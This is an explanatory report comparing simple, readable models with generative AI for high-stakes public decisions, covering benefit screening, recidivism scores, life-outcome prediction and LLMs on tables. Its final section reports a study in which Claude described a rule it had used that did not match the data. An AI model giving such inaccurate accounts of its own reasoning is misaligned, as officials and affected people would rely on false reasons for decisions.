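# When High-Stakes Public Systems Should Prefer Simpler, Predictable Models over Generative AI

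## Simple models, generative models and population-scale services

A government agency that pays benefits has to sort incoming claims, sending most straight to payment and a few to an investigator. It could use a written rule or a logistic regression, a formula that turns a handful of weighted facts into a probability. It could also use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Or it could use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text that produces its answer one piece of text at a time. LLMs are a kind of generative AI, which means systems that produce new text, images or code. Rules, points scores, short decision lists and small regressions are called simple models because a trained person can follow their working from input to output.

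Banks, identity registers and payment networks face versions of the same choice between simple and generative models. This choice matters most in a population-scale service, one that most people in a country depend on, because even a small error rate affects many people.

### One claim, four models

In an invented claim for housing benefit, the claimant declares an income of 1,150 euros a month, but her employer's latest return shows 1,400. She has moved twice in the past year and has received the benefit for four years. In an attached letter, she explains that her evening job ended in March and that her employer is slow with its paperwork.

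The written rule refers any claim with an income gap above 200 euros to an investigator, so a claim with a gap of 250 euros is referred. Nothing else on the form matters, and the same form always gets the same result. Some governments turn legislation itself into this kind of software, a practice known as Rules as Code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of New South Wales, where a state department translated a community gaming regulation into code in 2020 and the consumer regulator built a compliance tool on it. Most such work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on matters like benefit eligibility and tax calculation, where the law already fixes the answer. But no statute says that a 200-euro gap marks a false claim, so that threshold was chosen by someone at the agency.

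The logistic regression uses the gap in hundreds of euros ($x_1$), the number of moves ($x_2$) and the years on the benefit ($x_3$).

$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $b$ come from past claims, by a procedure that picks the values making the known outcomes most probable. Suppose they are −4.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1. Then

$$z = -4.2 + 0.6(2.5) + 0.4(2) - 0.1(4) = -2.3, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2.3}} \approx 0.09$$

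The formula gives a 9% chance that the claim is wrong. The agency also needs a threshold to turn this probability into a decision. If it refers every claim above 10%, this one goes to payment. A caseworker can check with a calculator how much the two house moves raised the score. Without them, $z$ would be −3.1 and the probability 4%.

Gradient-boosted trees use the same tabular data, with one row per person or transaction. The first tree might check whether the income gap exceeds 180 euros and whether the claimant has moved more than once, then add 0.09 to a running score. The second, fitted to the first tree's errors, might subtract 0.03. If the score starts at −4.6, because 1% of past claims were wrong, and 400 trees together add 2.9, the total is −1.7. The same curve converts that to 15%, so the claim now goes to the investigator. The trees' score may well be more accurate, since they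 can pick up combinations, such as an income gap that matters only after a recent move, that the regression misses unless someone adds them as extra variables. But the explanation for the score is a list of 400 small adjustments, which is too long for anyone to keep in mind.

Only the LLM can use the letter without a clerk first turning it into a column. The agency gives the LLM its instructions, the form and the letter as one long text, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, and repeats. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that the probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "refer" comes first with probability 0.5 and "claim" follows it with probability 0.8, the answer "refer claim" has probability 0.40. "Pay" might have 0.35, and the remaining 0.25 is spread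 over all other text, such as a request for a payslip. Software that samples from these probabilities can refer a claim on one run and pay the same claim on the next. The LLM may also write that the letter plausibly explains the gap, a sensible answer that the rule could never produce. But it generates that reason by the same process as the verdict, so the reason is not a record of the calculation that produced the verdict.

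A typed decision model is a newer kind of language model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, here "pay" and "refer", and produces no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed the first 28 papers on these models, which appeared within days of the release of a commercial version, Jev, in September 2026. The clearest gains were in speed and cost. The typed output itself had not been shown to improve accuracy over label probabilities read from a comparable ordinary model. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) found that a hosted model of this type followed the policy it was given but was sensitive to wording and systematically underconfident. Typed decision models also give human reviewers no written rationale to inspect.

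### Accuracy, opacity, predictability and contestability

Accuracy is how often the output is right. Opacity is how far people are unable to find out why a model gave a particular output. Predictability is how far people can know a system's output for a case in advance, and how far that output stays the same when someone resubmits or rewords the case. Contestability is an affected person's ability to learn the reason for a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. A system can easily have some of these properties without the others, though people arguing about "trustworthy" systems tend to treat all four as one.

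The boosted trees give this claim the same 15% every time the agency resubmits it, but they are still opaque. The 200-euro rule is clear, but it may be a bad one. If employers file late, it refers everyone whose pay has just fallen, including the people the benefit is meant to help. Opacity can also come from sources other than complexity. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. For example, even a one-line rule is opaque if the agency hides its 200-euro limit to prevent gaming.

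Accuracy and predictability separate too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how consistently AI agents (language models that carry out tasks using tools) succeed or fail on repeated attempts at the same task. They score each task as $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. A task that works half the time scores 0. One that fails every time scores 1, exactly like one that always works. Across 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study covers agents on multi-step tasks, so it says less about a single yes-or-no screening question. (Their vocabulary also differs: they keep "predictability" for whether a model's confidence matches its success, and call repeatability "consistency".)

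Contestability is the hardest of the four to define, though European law already requires some of it. The General Data Protection Regulation's safeguards against automated decisions include a right to contest them. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish contesting a decision, which means getting it revoked, from recourse, which helps a person get a different decision next time. Many explanation tools serve recourse. They might show the claimant that she would have passed if she had moved house once instead of twice. That could be true, but it is useless to her if her complaint is that her employer's return is out of date.

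Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, argue that such explanations show at most that a model errs somewhere near the person's case. They name three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision maker's own standards, and the invented claim may contain all three: a wrong figure in the file (the 1,400 euros), evidence that would reverse the outcome but never reached the model (the letter), and disagreement between equally good models (the regression gave 9% and the trees 15%, on either side of the threshold). The set of all models that predict about equally well on the same data, though they may work differently inside, is called a Rashomon set. If both models belong to it, the agency's choice between them, rather than anything about the claimant, settled her case.

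A readable model helps a claimant contest a decision because it shows which figure is worth checking. The claimant still needs an official with the power to correct that figure, so decisions from an opaque model with a well-staffed appeals desk could be easier to contest than those from a clear rule without one. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right to rerun a decision with changed inputs and use the results in an appeal, without the organisation disclosing the model's internals. Boosted trees would suit this well. With an LLM whose answer varies even when the inputs stay the same, the claimant could not tell whether her change had made the difference.

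### Scale and the arithmetic of errors

An error rate of 0.1% on a billion decisions is a million errors.

Several public systems already work at that scale. Digital public infrastructure (DPI) consists of shared digital systems that public bodies and private firms use to build their services. The OECD's *Digital public infrastructure for digital governments* counts digital identity, payments, data sharing, digital post and core government registries among its components. The *2025 State of Digital Public Infrastructure Report* surveyed 210 countries and found DPI-like identity systems in at least 64, payment systems in 97 and data exchange systems in 103. India has the best-known examples. Its biometric identity system, Aadhaar, had issued more than 1.44 billion numbers by March 2026 and handled 27.07 billion authentications in 2024–25, according to official figures in Biometric Update's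 *India is leading example of digital infrastructure, IMF says*. The payment network UPI processed 21.70 billion transactions in January 2026 alone. A hypothetical error rate of 0.1% would mean 27 million faulty authentications in the year and nearly 22 million faulty payments in the month. Because other services reuse the identity system, a person it fails to recognise may lose access to several of them at once.

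A single error rate also hides who bears the errors. Suppose the benefits agency screens 100,000 claims and later learns the truth about each.

| | Claim was wrong | Claim was correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to an investigator | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Paid | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The 4,950 are false positives (cases wrongly flagged), and the 200 are false negatives (cases wrongly missed). The base rate, the share of all cases that are of the kind sought, is 1%. The model catches 80% of the wrong claims and flags only 5% of the correct ones, but because the base rate is so low, 86% of the people it flags for investigation have done nothing wrong. If 10% of claims were wrong, the same model would flag 8,000 wrong claims and 4,500 correct ones, and most referrals would be justified. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such cases, because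 the model gets 94.85% of claims right, while an agency that simply paid everyone would get 99% right.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so about 20% of the events it gives a 20% probability should occur. Of the 5,750 referred claims, 800 (14%) were wrong. If the model had given those claims an average probability of 14%, it was calibrated for that group. If the average had been 40%, the agency would have expected 2,300 wrong claims and perhaps hired investigators for them.

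Even an accurate, well-calibrated model needs a threshold chosen for it. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong claims but also flags more honest people, and someone has to decide how many honest people it is acceptable to flag for each extra wrong claim caught. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in emergency triage, where the capable language models all ranked patients well but turning a ranking into action was difficult. The paper recommends that prompts state in ordinary language how to weigh different errors. The benefits agency should specify the same for its regression.

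### Deciding and assisting

The models discussed so far make the decision themselves, but most proposals for generative AI in government give it a smaller role. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final decision, and whether the system uses rules, regression or generative AI. This is stricter than the approach of officials, who often treat the fact that a system only assists as settling the matter. A system that summarizes a client's file for the officer judging eligibility is in scope. A chatbot that directs people to government websites is not, and neither is software that applies a plain legal age limit, because the test is whether the system replaces or assists human judgment.

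Under American federal policy, the test is whether an AI output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. The Office of Personnel Management's memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* states that an output generally does not if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, but that human oversight alone does not create an exemption. Real review takes staff time, which may be short. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. An officer with two minutes per file will mostly approve what the AI suggests, so the AI is in effect making the decisions.

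The risk also depends on the task. An LLM can explain a decision to the claimant, translate her letter, extract the income figure from a scanned payslip or draft the code for the 200-euro rule. Drafting code is the least risky of these because staff can test the code and freeze it before the first claim arrives, after which the agency is running a predictable rule. But the model has to read and translate documents afresh for every claim. If it misreads 1,150 as 1,750, even a clear rule will refer the claim on a false figure, and the log will record only that the rule was applied correctly. Still, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found LLMs useful to public-sector workers for drawing out the course of a case and the relevant facts, which no regression on a table can do.

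Researchers disagree about how much to rely on simple models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read directly. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) reports that simple models won 80% of the published high-stakes comparisons it classed as having shifting conditions, though by its own account the sample suffers from publication bias and covers only fields that publish such tests. Payment companies have moved toward more complex models, training foundation models on billions of transactions. These are large networks trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They need not generate any text, so choosing a complex model does not have to mean choosing a generative one. For each task, an agency has to find out how many errors the more complex model would prevent, who would bear the remaining ones, and whether the gain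 justifies a decision that people can less easily foresee, understand or overturn.

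## Predicting reoffending and life outcomes with a few variables

Courts in the United States use risk scores in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, as do some child-protection agencies in their own work. These scores use facts already on file to forecast events such as an arrest in the next two years. Researchers have compared short formulas with much larger ones on many such forecasts, and the larger ones have usually been only slightly more accurate, if at all.

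### COMPAS and the two-variable regression

The best-known score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), whose formula is a trade secret of the company Equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a defendant answers 137 questions after arrest, including whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for general and for violent reoffending, and labels them low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10). COMPAS has assessed more than a million people since 1998, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019).

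Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested how much those 137 answers add. They selected 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose COMPAS scores and later arrests were public. They paid 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to read 50 short descriptions each. Each description gave seven facts about one defendant, covering sex, age, the current charge and earlier offences as an adult and as a juvenile. Participants guessed whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years and learned the right answer immediately after each guess.

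The average participant was right 62% of the time. Pooling the answers about each defendant raised that to 67%, against 65.2% for COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) calls these two results statistically the same. Dressel and Farid also fitted two logistic regressions. One used the seven facts and was right 66.6% of the time. The other used only age and the number of previous convictions, and was almost exactly as accurate as COMPAS. About 48% of the defendants were arrested again, so a court that predicted "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 52% of the time. All these methods improve on that by about 10 to 15 percentage points.

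Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, thought the experiment had made things easy for the participants. It showed them only the most predictive facts and corrected them after every answer, whereas a judge reads a long file and may never learn what the defendant did next. With 645 new participants, Lin and colleagues reproduced the tie on the original data: 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. On three other datasets, people did worse than the algorithms. For example, 11% of defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime. On that question COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time, while participants without feedback managed only 60%, because they kept overestimating the risk. (Predicting that nobody would be arrested also gives 89%.)

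Ranking is a better test when the outcome is rare. In data from a southwestern state, Lin and colleagues sorted people by predicted risk and measured what share of those who later returned to prison were in the riskier half. The share was 58%, slightly better than chance, for participants who saw ten extra facts on matters such as work and substance use. It was 74% for the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, another questionnaire score, and 80% for a logistic regression that used the same facts as the participants. So courts have reason to prefer a statistical score to unaided judgement, and the best score in this test was a simple one. The regression did need more than two variables, since it ranked people less well without the ten extra facts.

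### A rule list found by search

A computer can also search for the shortest rule that predicts well. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that Cynthia Rudin helped develop, does this for lists of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a list that it found in the Broward County data:

| | Condition | Prediction |
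|---|---|---|
| If | male and aged 18–20 | arrest within two years |
| otherwise, if | aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences | arrest within two years |
| otherwise, if | more than three prior offences | arrest within two years |
| otherwise | | no arrest |

The list flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not a woman of the same age and record. It flags a 22-year-old with three prior offences but clears him at 24 if his record stays the same. A defence lawyer can see that these cut-offs are crude.

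CORELS chooses the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{misclassified cases}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

where $n$ is the number of past cases. With $\lambda = 0.005$, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses mathematical results that rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

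*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 66.5% for such lists and 66.0% for COMPAS over ten test samples. Accuracy varied by almost two points between samples, so the half-point difference does not show that either is more accurate. Both wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones. Making the model readable did not remove that gap, but it did make the gap easier to investigate. The list has no race variable, so anyone can see that the difference must come in through age, sex and the number of earlier offences.

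This comparison shows that COMPAS, a long secret questionnaire, predicted no better than age and criminal record. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the result is not a defeat for complex machine learning, though people often cite it as one. Rudin notes that the documentation suggests COMPAS would be readable if Equivant published it, so in Burrell's terms its opacity comes from secrecy. For complex models, Rudin cites separate studies of reoffending in which standard machine learning methods and readable ones scored about the same.

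### Why an explanation can misdescribe a model

An agency with an opaque model can add an explanation tool, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that this cannot work as intended, because an imitation that matched the original in every case could replace it. If the imitation does not always match, some of its explanations are wrong (a tenth of them, if it agrees with the original 90% of the time), and a person reading an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of those.

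Even perfect agreement on the outputs would not be enough, because two models can reach the same outputs from different facts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in these data, and never use race itself. In that case "she scored high because she is Black" would fit the scores and still be false about the calculation. (This does not make COMPAS fair. The unequal error rates are there whichever variables cause them.)

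An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that affected a network's answer. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Longer questionnaires are more likely to contain data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of answers independently, about 75% of questionnaires with 137 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% when a rule needs only three facts. Judges also have to weigh factors that the score omits. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

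Her objection applies to imitations of the original model. *Beyond Explanation* proposes rerunning the original model with changed inputs, which avoids the objection because the answers come from the model that made the decision. But a judge still cannot learn from a list of reruns how to combine the score with information missing from the file.

### Rashomon sets and noisy outcomes

None of this would matter much if readable models were less accurate, since a court might then accept some opacity for fewer mistakes. Rudin argues that for many problems there is no such trade-off. Let $L(f)$ be the error rate of a model $f$ and $\hat f$ the most accurate model anyone has found. In symbols, the Rashomon set is

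$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \varepsilon\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. The argument that this set probably contains a simple model has four steps.

1. The outcome is noisy. Two people with the same age and record go different ways, so even the best model is often wrong.
2. Noise makes models hard to tell apart. If a model is wrong 35% of the time, luck alone moves its measured error on 1,000 test cases by about 1.5 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65/1000}$). If it is wrong 1% of the time, luck moves the figure by only 0.3 points.
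3. Very flexible models then fit the noise in past cases and fail on new ones, so analysts turn to simpler families of models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that in these families a larger share of all the models is nearly as good as the best.
4. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones. If the set is wide enough to hold everything close to some wiggly curve, it will probably hold a smoother curve too.

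Rudin words this argument conditionally, as a claim about what is likely. It does not guarantee that a good simple model exists for any particular dataset, and finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time. "Simple" also has to include more than linear models, because a linear model makes risk change with age at a constant rate, while the real risk of reoffending falls and then levels off. Rudin would count any model that fits on an index card as simple, including small optimised decision trees and additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable.

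Her own experience predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, including manhole fires, fits the theory. She worked from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Engineers who could read the models spotted errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that the argument does not extend to image recognition or language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label has almost no noise. The argument's first step depends on noise and therefore fails, and very large neural networks dominate both fields. A single pixel also means nothing by itself, unlike a variable such as "three prior offences", so a short rule about pixels would be useless. Image models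 can still be made partly readable. Rudin describes one that identifies a bird by comparing its head or throat with stored examples. It is about as accurate as an ordinary network, but it is still a deep network.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions another exception, which is when a complicated function generates the labels without noise. Public agencies have many such labels. If a long statute sets the amount of a benefit, a three-line approximation will pay many people the wrong amount, so the agency has to code the whole statute.

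The argument therefore covers only part of the housing claim in the previous section. A short formula may do as well as any other method at predicting whether the claimant will be in arrears next year, because that forecast is noisy. But a language model may be the best tool for checking whether her letter says that her evening job ended in March, since that question has a right answer.

Rudin proposes that no organisation be allowed to use a black box for high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule is more useful to start with, because nobody could enforce the stronger one without those figures.

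### The Fragile Families Challenge

COMPAS was a weak model to compare against. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) gave complex models a much better chance to predict well. It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15 through interviews with parents, teachers and the children, home visits and psychological tests. In 2017 the organisers released 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. They invited researchers to predict the outcomes for the rest, and 160 teams made valid submissions.

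The six outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or joined job training. The organisers scored each entry on families that the teams had never been able to check their predictions against, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

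Here $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar y$ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect entry scores 1, and an entry that predicts that average for every family scores 0.

The best entries had an $R^2$ of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.19 means that the root mean square error was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child. The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus the outcome or something close to it at age 9. The benchmark came close to the best entry on every outcome and beat many other entries.

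The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth. Combining the predictions hardly improved them. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for the families that had experienced the event. A housing office that wanted to find families about to lose their homes would therefore have done badly with any of the 160 models.

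Because those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested 484 outcomes from the same study. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and compared the best one with a regression on a single, automatically selected variable. The best models had a median $R^2$ of 0.03, and their median gain over the one-variable regression was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was 0.06.

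The few large gains could also be misleading. For the child's height at 15, the winning model scored 0.62, while a regression that used only the child's sex scored 0.33. When Cantrell and colleagues added height at age 9 as a second variable, the regression also reached 0.62.

### Registers, life2vec and language models

A few thousand families may be too few for modern methods to learn from, but Denmark and the Netherlands keep registers that cover everyone. Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained life2vec on the Danish registers. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, and it treats a life as a sequence of events, much as an LLM treats a text as a sequence of words. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) instead turns Dutch register records into ordinary prose, partly because the usual method, condensing scattered records into one row of numbers per person, can lose information.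 In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tuned a 24-billion-parameter LLM on survey histories, hoping that what it had already learned from text would make up for the small number of people.

A Dutch contest called PreFer tested several of these ideas on one outcome, having a child within three years. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report the results. In total, 147 researchers made predictions for residents aged 18 to 45. Some models used a survey of about 1,400 people and others used registers, with 4 million people for training. The contest scored them by

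$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of predicted births that happened and $R$ is the share of actual births that the model predicted.

| Data | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Logistic regression on a few demographic variables | 0.19 |
| Registers | Life2vec, retrained for this task | 0.57 |
| Registers | LLM, retrained on life histories written as text | 0.57 |
| Registers | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.59 |
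| Survey | Logistic regression on a few demographic variables | 0.25 |
| Survey | Logistic regression on stated intention to have children | 0.64 |
| Survey | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.76 |

The transformer and the LLM did slightly worse than boosted trees, a much older method. But the trees scored three times as high as the demographic regression on both kinds of data, which is the best evidence in this section for using a complex model. That margin probably overstates the trees' advantage. Births occurred in 15% of the register sample, so predicting a birth for everyone gives $P = 0.15$, $R = 1$ and an F1 of 0.26. The regression scored lower, presumably because it rarely gave anyone a high enough probability to count as a predicted birth. Lowering the threshold would have raised its score without changing the model.

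In the survey data, a regression on people's own answers about whether and when they wanted children scored 0.64, and 62% of the submitted models failed to beat it. The register score of 0.59 and the survey score of 0.76 are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues ran the best register model and the best survey model on the same people, the survey model had the smaller error, even though it was trained on about a thousand people and the register model on millions.

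In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four LLMs also estimated people's current life satisfaction in 64 countries less accurately than ordinary linear regression did. Those LLMs are now well out of date, so this result is weak evidence about today's models.

### Models, data or chance

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

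$$\mathrm{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X]-\hat f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

$X$ is everything on file about a person, $Y$ is the outcome and $\hat f$ is the model. Irreducible error arises because people with identical files can have different outcomes, so no model that uses the same file can remove it. Learning error is the distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with that file. Better methods and more cases can reduce it.

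To find out where the errors came from, the team interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study, including many whose children's grades were far from the best model's predictions. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a four-point scale for one boy, whom the team calls Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out. Data collected when he was nine could not have included these events.

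Hennessey's outcome was 1.25, against a predicted 2.71. At age nine, she had told interviewers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. That answer could describe either a distant relationship or one with physical fights and calls to the police, so a better question might have improved the prediction in her case.

More data does not easily solve this. Adding people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Irreducible error falls when variables are added, but the model then has more to learn. Even a linear model has 500,500 weights to estimate if it uses 1,000 variables and all their pairwise combinations. In PreFer, the best register model improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people.

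Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error in predicting births came from chance. They simulated people whose outcomes depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance events, including how quickly a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy succeeds and whether contraception fails. A model given everything except the chance events would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register data. The best real score was 0.59, so these chance events explain only part of the shortfall. The rest could come from missing facts, weak methods or other kinds of chance, such as a couple splitting up.

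Models seem to limit predictions of outcomes years ahead less than data or chance do. Very different methods got similar scores, and all five of the top register models missed the same 21% of people who had a child. The data matter more, as the question about intentions shows. Chance also matters, and better records will not remove it. For school grades, Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing variables that would have improved the predictions much. An agency that wants better long-range forecasts should usually spend money on asking people better questions before buying a larger model.

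Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the horizon is very short or when an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide, as it was for height. Social services often forecast weeks or months ahead, which should help. But an agency has to apply last year's patterns to next year's cases, whereas Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years.

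A tie between a simple and a complex model also does not show that either is good enough to use, since a readable rule can match a complex model and still be wrong about a third of defendants. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to ask first whether the achievable accuracy is adequate for the decision, and then whether a complex model improves on it enough to justify using it. Services that offer help also have the option of providing more of it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites theoretical work by Perdomo which found that, when help is very scarce, expanding it usually does more good than targeting the existing amount better.

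## Language models making predictions from tables

In the Dutch contest on predicting births, an LLM scored nearly as well as boosted trees, but only after researchers retrained it on life histories. An official is more likely to paste a spreadsheet into a chatbot and ask which new cases resemble the old problem cases. Several groups tested this kind of use in 2026. LLMs did poorly when the table was all numbers and included many past cases. They did better when labelled cases were scarce, when the column names were descriptive, or when the useful information was in free text.

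### A whole table in one prompt

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model when they ran the study. They sent it three files in one message: the past cases, the correct label for each, and the new cases. Claude had to return a label for every new case in a single pass. It could not run code, and the columns had numbers instead of names. (Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which makes a competing model for tables, so her employer has an interest in the result.)

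Eight classical classifiers got the same rows. They included logistic regression, boosted trees and nearest neighbours, a method from the 1950s that copies the labels of the most similar past cases. To average over datasets of different difficulty, Garnelo and Czarnecki rescaled each accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy of always guessing the commonest label}}{\text{accuracy of the best classical method} - \text{accuracy of always guessing the commonest label}}$$

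If guessing gets 60% right and the best classical method gets 90%, an LLM that gets 72% right scores 0.4, because its 12-point gain over guessing is 40% of the 30-point gap. On 11 small datasets of 150 to 690 rows, Claude averaged 0.42, with a raw accuracy of 64%.

Garnelo and Czarnecki started with 19 datasets, many of them textbook examples that were probably in Claude's training data, labels included. To check for this, they removed every example of one class and then asked for predictions on new cases from that class. A method that learns only from the examples it is given can never predict the missing label, and all eight classical methods scored zero. Claude recovered the labels of two famous datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer, almost perfectly, and largely recovered those of two others. The check may overcount memorisation, because a model could also guess that new cases belong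 to another class if they resemble none of the examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped all four datasets anyway, along with four on which no method beat guessing. Agencies should be equally wary of vendors' demonstrations on public data.

### Four explanations that failed

People who work with LLMs have several explanations for why the models do poorly on tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested four of them by changing the data and checking whether the models did better.

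One possibility is that LLMs need cleanly separated classes. When the researchers shifted one class away from the other until they no longer overlapped, every method improved, but Claude improved least, ending only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.

Claude could still find the columns in a table flattened into lines of text. When the researchers added the correct answer as an extra column, among as many as 60 others, Claude found and copied it almost every time. Long decimals were not the problem either, since rounding every number to one decimal place changed nothing. Asking for fewer answers at a time did not help, as the score was 0.41 instead of 0.42 when each prompt contained a half or a quarter of the new cases.

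### More columns, worse predictions

The number of columns did matter. To vary it without choosing which facts to keep, Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection, which replaces a row $x$ of $D$ numbers with a row $x'$ of $d$ numbers:

$$x' = Rx$$

$R$ is a table of random weights, so every new column is a different mixture of all the old ones. The clearest test began with 20 artificial problems that had only two columns each, then spread those two numbers over 4, 8 and up to 64 mixed columns, which neither added nor removed information. The classical methods did as well as before or better, while Claude's score fell steeply.

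The 11 benchmark datasets showed the same pattern. Each additional column lowered Claude's score by 0.009 on average, while every classical method stayed level or improved. With about 16 or more mixed columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common label. Real tables are easier because a single column, such as the number of earlier arrests, may predict much of the outcome by itself. That probably explains why Claude still averaged 0.42 on the unmixed tables, some of which had more than 30 columns.

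Nobody knows how Claude arrives at its predictions on tables with many columns. With two columns, it behaved much like nearest neighbours, agreeing with that method on 91% of points. With more columns, the closest of 252 classical models agreed with it on only 65% of cases. In 14 of the 20 two-column problems, the rule Claude said it had used did not match the data, yet its predictions were largely right in four of those 14. An official who put the stated rule in a decision letter would often give a false reason.

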